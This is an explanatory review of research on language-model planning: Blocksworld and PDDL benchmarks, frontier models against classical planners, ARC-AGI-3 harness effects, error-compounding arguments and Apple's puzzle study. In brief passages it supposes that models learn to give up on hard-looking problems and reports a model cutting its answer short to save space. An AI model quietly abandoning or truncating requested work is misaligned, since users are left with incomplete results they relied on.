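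A model's depth limits how complicated a plan it can make without writing it down. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break at around layer 30. Later tokens can read it from there only in higher layers, so the model has to do any further work on the plan in those layers. Choosing a rhyming word and a phrase to fit it takes few steps, but a long plan in which each move depends on the last could need more layers than are left.

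Next-token training may also put too little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", teacher forcing supplies "an" and training continues from the correct word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan were less sure that it could teach planning from scratch, since a reward can reinforce a good plan only if the model sometimes produces one.

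Hanna and Ameisen found little complex internal planning in Qwen3. They still recommend checking for it as models grow, because people who read only the chain of thought would miss it.

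## How well do models plan, and how has that changed?

Rhyming a couplet takes very little planning. Researchers in automated planning study problems whose solutions can be hundreds of steps long, and a program can check every step. Much of the evidence that language models cannot plan came from such problems. In most of the newer tests, the models wrote a chain of thought before answering, so the results show what they can do over many forward passes, not in one.

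### A planning problem with four blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave a model this small problem as a worked example:

```
Start           Goal

  1
  4             2   4
  2   3         1   3
```

A state is a list of the facts true at one moment. At the start, block 1 is on block 4, block 4 is on block 2, blocks 2 and 3 are on the table, nothing is on block 1 or block 3, and the hand is empty. The goal consists of only two facts, that block 2 is on block 1 and that block 4 is on block 3.

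The hand has four possible actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y with nothing on x; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; nothing is on y |
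| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; nothing is on y | x is on y; the hand is empty |

This plan reaches the goal:

1. Unstack 1 from 4.
2. Put down 1.
3. Unstack 4 from 2.
4. Stack 4 on 3.
5. Pick up 2.
6. Stack 2 on 1.

A program can check a plan without human judgment by starting from the initial state and taking the actions in order. If an action's preconditions are true, the program applies the effects and moves on. If not, it rejects the plan. A plan that began by picking up block 2 would fail immediately, because block 4 is above it. After the last action, the program checks that every goal fact is true.

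The plan above is also the shortest possible. Blocks 1, 4 and 2 all have to move, and each move takes two actions.

Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. In Blocksworld, four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and ten have almost 59 million. But putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always works, and it never takes more than four actions per block. A long plan is therefore not always hard to find, and finding the shortest plan is much harder than finding any plan.

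Planning researchers write such problems in a standard format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the actions, and another describes the starting state and the goal. A classical planner is a program that reads these files and searches for a plan.

### The early record

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, in 2023. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp note in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). Models of the time could not reliably solve even problems this small.

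Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued that language models retrieve approximate plans. Training text contains many descriptions of people stacking and unstacking things, so a model can produce a familiar-looking plan without working out what is true after each action. Bohnet and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that language models lack an internal model of the world with which to simulate their actions. Kambhampati accepted that they could help with planning, for example by making suggestions to a conventional program.

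Renaming everything in a problem tests this idea. PlanBench includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, that keeps the rules but changes the names. With random names, "unstack 1 from 4" might become "qpx w7 k2". The files still give the preconditions and effects of "qpx", so they contain everything a planner needs. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of the names, so it does exactly as well as before. A model that finds plans by association with words such as "block" and "stack" should fail, and early models almost always did.

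The test alone cannot settle the question. A model that reasons properly might still lose some accuracy because meaningless names are easy to mix up, and a model that relies on memory might recognise the puzzle from the structure of its rules.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, credits o1 and its successor o3 with the first real progress by language models on the foundation's original visual reasoning puzzles. But o1 was still unreliable at planning. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, o1-preview solved 10 to 12 per cent of problems by itself and about 43 per cent with external planning software, according to tests by Valmeekam and colleagues cited in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026).

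### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on much harder problems than those in PlanBench. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the chance that models had seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. They first published results in November 2025 and later added newer models.

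Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains, a list of common mistakes and an instruction to provide only the plan. Reasoning models could still write a chain of thought first. A standard program called VAL checked the plans.

The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in research on language models and planning, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. In the disguised tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

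| System | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of its improvement over GPT-4.1.

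The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
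| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles that collect samples and images | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. It leads by 11 tasks overall and attempted each task once, so a different mix of domains or a second run could reverse the order. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than any of the models solved.

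The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

### What the disguise changed

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks when they were disguised, a drop of about 6 per cent. GPT-5 solved 26 per cent fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer. Familiar names still help, but the best model depends on them much less than earlier ones did.

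Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the disguised domains. In its chain of thought, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules, but it never identified the other four. Its net loss was seven tasks in each group. If solving a puzzle depended mainly on recognising it, the model should have lost far more in the domains it failed to identify.

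This is strong evidence against the idea that models plan only by matching familiar words. However, the model wrote many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks, which lack those words, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

Accounts of these results sometimes overstate the size of the solutions. Bohnet and colleagues say that models solve Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, with plans of 1,194 steps, but 477 is the number of blocks in the largest task in the set, and 1,194 is the length of LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan. The longest plan that Corrêa and colleagues report from a model has 1,729 steps and came from GPT-5.

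That plan is for Miconic, the lift domain, which has up to 470 passengers. The lift can carry them one at a time by going to a passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. This takes at most four actions per passenger, or 1,880 for all 470. Tracking so many passengers without a mistake is impressive, but it requires no search.

### How close are the plans to the shortest?

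A valid plan can be much longer than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by unstacking everything onto the table first, which wastes moves when part of a tower is already correct.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared plans from Gemini 3 Pro with the shortest possible ones. Most of their Blocksworld problems ask for a single new tower, and a simple formula gives the minimum length:

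minimum length = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

The goal blocks are the blocks in the new tower. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does adding each goal block after the first. In one 50-block problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

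They made the problems harder in four ways:

| What increased | Valid plans | Plans of minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one goal block in total | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 16 of 33 | 16 |

(The main text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for the two sets that add only towers, but the detailed results show about a third.)

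Even the shortest possible plans were sometimes very long, with up to 788 steps. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model's plans stay close to the minimum length until the model suddenly starts to fail. That fits two of the four sets. In the other two, some valid plans were much longer than necessary, including one of 456 steps where 268 would have been enough.

When each tower has at most one goal block, the towers don't affect one another. A model that removes only the blocks in its way, then stacks the goal blocks in order, produces a shortest plan. With two goal blocks in a tower, it must also identify when it can move a block straight to the new tower instead of putting it on the table. On these problems, most of the tested model's valid plans were longer than necessary, typically by 25 to 35 per cent. This suggests that the model had a good routine for the simpler problems but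 did not reliably find a better one for the harder ones.

LAMA solved only seven of the 33 problems in which everything increased, and a planner designed to find shortest plans solved none. But Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes in their study. The planners also had to use general search methods on problems that a short program written for them could solve directly.

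Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of a successful plan, so a 500-step plan took about 23,500. We would expect a steady rate like this if the model works through the plan in writing, one action at a time. The summaries of its reasoning also fit this explanation, since they list the blocks above each goal block and then the moves that clear them.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as graphs related to the path-star puzzle and renamed the actions. The model then solved 14 of the 33 problems in the combined set, down from 16.

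### Sokoban and the empty corridor

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Looking ahead therefore matters more than in Blocksworld, where the hand can undo any move. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

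Monti and colleagues removed almost all of the difficulty from their puzzles. Each puzzle was a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only had to keep moving towards the goal. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations, and each model tried every puzzle eight times.

Monti and colleagues tested three models, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and all three became much less accurate once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on planning ahead, possibly caused by the architecture.

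Their own results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model loses count. A corridor offers no choices, so the model's only real task is to count squares in a row of identical characters, and small errors accumulate as they do in long multiplication. If the model had a 2 per cent chance of losing count at each square, it would get a 25-square corridor right about 60 per cent of the time and a 100-square one about 13 per cent.

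In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to translate the map into PDDL, and a classical planner found the solution. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though using the planner should have removed any weakness in planning. The model often described corridors with the wrong length, especially vertical ones. Monti and colleagues accept that counting is the main bottleneck.

The models also sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. This is a weakness in using a chain of thought, but we can infer little from it about the effect of the number of layers.

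### Two planning abilities

Planning may not be a single ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that divides planning into eight types of question, with 130 questions of each type. For the four-block problem above, one type of question would be which actions are possible now. Another would require the model to name a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan, such as the hand holding block 4.

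Huang and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, then analysed the answers with a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has one ability score θ, each question has one difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They compared this with versions that have several abilities. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity has two abilities, and it calculates a probability for each and multiplies them. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18, so being strong in one ability cannot make up for being weak in the other.

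Operational reasoning, the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they change, improved with model size and with a chain of thought. Structural enumeration, the ability to work out which states and actions are reachable at all and which facts must hold at some point in every plan, hardly improved with either. With a chain of thought, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about whether a plan works, but only 7 per cent of questions about which actions can ever become possible.

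This model's accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent when it was given a complete and correct list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35 per cent, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong states.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use such a list but cannot produce one. That explains only part of the weakness, because providing the evidence raised accuracy on reachable actions only from 7 to 10 per cent and did not help with landmarks.

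The study did not include any of the leading closed models, so structural enumeration may improve at larger scales. In theory, enumeration should also be difficult because the number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the size of a problem. When it does, no model could list them all in a chain of thought of reasonable length.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The error rate per step helps reconcile a 1,729-step success with a 25-step failure. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, an even chance of completing 25 steps requires an error rate of about 2.7 per cent per step, while 1,729 steps requires about 0.04 per cent. A stronger model, or a format that makes each step easier, can therefore make much longer plans possible. The models in the corridor test were weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they had to count identical characters, whereas PDDL gives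 every object a name.

The kind of problem matters as much as the length. Frontier models do best when they can repeat a short routine, as in Spanner and Childsnack. They do worse when early choices restrict later ones, as in Sokoban, or when the plan has to coordinate many vehicles, as in Rovers. Their weakness in structural enumeration might be one reason, because avoiding a dead end requires knowing what will still be reachable after a move. No study has tested that connection directly.

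The studies also measure success differently. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, while Monti and colleagues accept only the shortest. On towers with two goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan in 18 of 50 cases, but the shortest plan in only five.

### Acting without instructions

Unlike all these tests, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, doesn't give the model the rules or the goal. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out from the results what the actions do and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

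The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level that it completes, the basic formula is:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If a typical successful human needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels have more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score.

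The Foundation says that humans can solve all of the environments, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it without training.

When the benchmark came out, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outperformed the classical planners on standard tasks, scored 0.40 per cent. It could often find a plan when given the rules, but it could not work out the rules and the goal itself.

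Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms this result and gives scores under two test conditions, which differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

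| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found that the harness affects a model's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on.

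Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, much as a human player remembers their recent thoughts, so TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. In early tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness that did contain hand-written strategies raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one environment but left it at 0 in another.

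Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it wrote short notes to track the game and plan ahead. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order.

Other leading models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2's score also came from the provider's harness. Many smaller or cheaper models are still far behind, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 5.81 per cent in October.

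These scores show that the best models can explore an unfamiliar system, work out its rules and goal, and act efficiently. The games are fairly small and fully predictable, with fixed goals. ARC Prize does not claim that solving them amounts to human-level general intelligence.

The benchmark also cannot show how much planning happens in a single forward pass. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", a model can write notes before it acts, and Astra's architecture may give it more computation per token than a standard model.

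### Which claims still hold?

The best reasoning models now solve hundreds of new planning tasks without tools, including disguised ones, so it is no longer true that language models cannot produce correct plans by themselves. Newport's 2024 prediction that no amount of scaling would make LLMs capable of true planning has also failed, if planning means producing plans that work. Much of the improvement probably came from training for reasoning, so the prediction may have been closer to correct about scaling alone.

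A weaker form of Kambhampati's argument is still plausible. Models might retrieve general procedures, such as clearing the blocks in the way and then stacking, and adapt them to the problem. This requires much more than retrieving an approximate plan, because the model has to track the state correctly through hundreds of actions. But it is not a search that compares alternatives, and it would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's plans got worse when two goal blocks shared a tower.

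Language models can also return an invalid plan or miss an easy one. A correctly built classical planner returns only valid plans, and some planners are guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues, who did not test problems involving timing or numerical quantities, report that classical planners also keep a clear advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals may do better than the models in these studies.

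The success of these models is evidence against LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot plan. It doesn't affect his narrower objection to direct answers, because the models could write thousands of tokens before giving a plan.

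## Why do models fail on longer or slightly altered versions of problems they can solve?

GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for the lift puzzle, while GPT-5-mini often failed to push a box along an empty corridor of 50 squares. Gaps like this are common in language models, and a lack of serial depth is only one possible cause. Splitting text into tokens may hide the characters a model needs to count, or the model may misread a picture. A model may also have learned a method that works only on problems like those in its training data. Chance also matters, because software usually chooses each token by sampling, which means picking it at random according to the model's probabilities.

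An experiment that changes one thing at a time can help to tell these causes apart:

| Possible cause | A test for it |
|---|---|
| Too few layers | Let the model write out the steps, and compare this with filler text |
| Tokenisation | Put spaces between the characters |
| Perception | Replace the picture with an accurate description in words |
| Training data | Change the names and numbers without making the problem harder |
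| Sampling | Pick the most probable token every time |

None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, writing out the steps adds serial depth, but it can also break a string into separate characters, so either effect could explain an improvement.

### LeCun's formula for compounding errors

LeCun's argument about length is separate from his argument about layers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites his slides for a March 2023 debate, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the text so far, including its own earlier output.

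Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong. The first token is then right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and the same reasoning gives the result for n tokens:

P(no errors) = (1 − e)^n

However small e is, this probability approaches zero as n grows.

The Tower of Hanoi is a useful example because its solutions get long quickly. The player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the other n − 1 back onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves. The table applies the formula to moves instead of tokens.

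| Discs | Moves | Success with 1 error in 100 moves | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

The formula applies to anything that makes mistakes at a constant rate, including a person copying a long list of numbers. It does not involve the number of layers, so a deeper model with the same error rate would have the same problem.

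Sinha and colleagues use the formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. If p is the accuracy of each step, the length H that a model can complete with a success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases H, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, from 69 to 693. On a benchmark of short questions, the same improvement would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point.

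### Can a model recover from an error?

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a blog post on Stanford's computer science website, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from a mistake.

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model of recovery. At each step, a system that is on track has a probability e of going off track, and one that is off track has a probability r of getting back. As the text gets longer, the share of time the system spends on track approaches r / (r + e), which is about 91 per cent when e = 0.001 and r = 0.01. LeCun's formula with the same e gives a success rate of 0.005 per cent after 10,000 steps.

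The two models predict differently shaped curves for success rate against task length, so an experiment could distinguish them. Miranda proposes such an experiment but reports no results. The systems in the proposed experiment include a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects invalid steps so that the model can go back and try again. A developer can also split a long task among many separate model calls and check each one. If the system can recover from errors, the error rate of a single step no longer determines how long a task the whole system can complete.

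An earlier online discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, discusses why recovery might be hard. One commenter describes a model that wrongly writes, while analysing a chess game, that a queen was captured. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has had little training in handling them. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its later moves stop making sense.

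Another commenter replies that a model can write a wrong answer in its chain of thought and then correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which is impossible under the formula. The first commenter accepts this for factual errors but still expects long outputs to drift away from the kind of text the model was trained on. This drift is not necessarily harmful, since text can differ from the training data and still be correct.

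Whether an error is permanent also depends on the task. In a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, a pointless but legal move only makes the solution longer, but an illegal move makes the whole list invalid. A model can still draft the list in its chain of thought and correct it before giving its final answer.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of failures on longer problems is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides along a row with one empty space. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

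The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. A program checked the moves one by one. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which the collapse began |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 moves for n discs | 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
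| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 moves for three pairs | 3 pairs |

Shojaee and colleagues also compared the reasoning models with versions that did not write a long chain of thought. These versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both failed on the largest.

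As a puzzle grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more tokens. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, even though they were mostly far below their output limit. This drop was clearest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning. It could also come from training, if models have learned to give up on problems that look hopeless or to avoid very long answers.

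Neither length nor serial depth explains why models do better on some puzzles than on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but usually went wrong by the fourth or fifth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

A constant error rate does not fit the results either. A first error around move 100 in the ten-disc puzzle corresponds to an error rate of about 1 per cent per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disc puzzle 73 per cent of the time, but it almost always succeeded. With twelve discs, it sometimes failed before move 50.

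To check whether sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always output the most probable token. The model did no better, and it never solved the eight-disc puzzle, which it had solved 18 per cent of the time with sampling.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, so in principle the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics pointed out that the models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, in which case being given it would not help. The team responded with results from Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, which also showed no improvement.

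However, the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to explore many wrong paths and keep track of them, so this test does not isolate the ability to follow known steps. The Tower of Hanoi test does this better because its algorithm leads directly to the solution.

### Marcus's reading and the replies

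In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, writes that the study confirmed an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks can generalise to problems similar to their training data but tend to break down on problems outside it. He was struck that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 per cent of the time, although beginners in computer science can write a program that solves it.

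Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with that reliability. This is a reasonable standard for a useful system, but it shifts the argument from whether models reason to whether they are reliable, and a system can reason without being reliable.

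The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections.

First, models may stop because the answer is too long. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for twelve discs but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen had estimated that only much smaller puzzles would fit, on the assumption that models had to write out the full list of moves many times. Under the corrected estimate, the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight discs. Lawsen argues that models stop before they reach the limit, perhaps because they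 misjudge how much room they have.

The position of the errors is evidence against this. A model that stops early leaves a list that is correct but incomplete, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 in the eight-disc puzzle. Saving space may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but not wrong moves this early.

Lawsen's second objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original study mistakenly included such puzzles and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs. Neither change affects the main result, because the models were already failing on three pairs and eight discs.

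Third, Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so with high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but they could have learned the program from the many copies on the web. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and compared a model using code to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand.

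One side was testing whether models know the procedure, and the other whether they can carry it out for 255 moves without a slip. The models of early 2025 were much better at knowing the procedure than at carrying it out. Limited serial depth probably didn't cause the slips. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires very little work, since every second move shifts the smallest disc in a fixed direction and the rules then allow only one other useful move. The model also writes down each move before making the next, so it can use all its layers again for each one.

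### Carrying out a plan without errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Because the model writes the total after every turn, each turn needs only enough serial depth for one lookup and one addition.

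Almost all the models did the first turn perfectly when they answered without a chain of thought. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an error rate of nearly 5 per cent per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's totals in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the same style may also continue a pattern of mistakes.

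One mistake leads to others, which contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent and makes the problem worse than he concluded. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, so text length was no longer a problem for them. They still made more mistakes when the record contained errors.

With reasoning switched on, however, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less fresh. Showing models without reasoning only the most recent turns also helped. Telling models to check their earlier answers did not work reliably, partly because they made new mistakes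 while checking.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to give the final total. Each model's score was the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Large models without a chain of thought | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's implies about one per 540. Both models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

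Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, and a few dozen layers should be enough for seven of them, so the low scores without a chain of thought are weak evidence of limited depth. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a task believed to lie outside TC0, multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices. Without a chain of thought, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices. This takes only a lookup, eight multiplications that can run in parallel, and four additions, so the failure probably comes from unreliable arithmetic, not from the length of the chain. To test for depth, researchers would need to start with a model that multiplies two matrices reliably and measure its accuracy as they add more.

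Self-conditioning may also affect practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts from three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of them involved something similar, such as repeating an action that had already failed. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Models sometimes fail on altered problems that are no longer than the originals. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by many of the same Apple researchers, was an early test of this. It contains the school word problems with changed names and numbers that Kurtulush used. A model that has learned the method should be about as accurate on the changed problems as on the originals. Sinha and colleagues cite the paper as part of a line of research that treats failures on simple tasks as an inability to reason.

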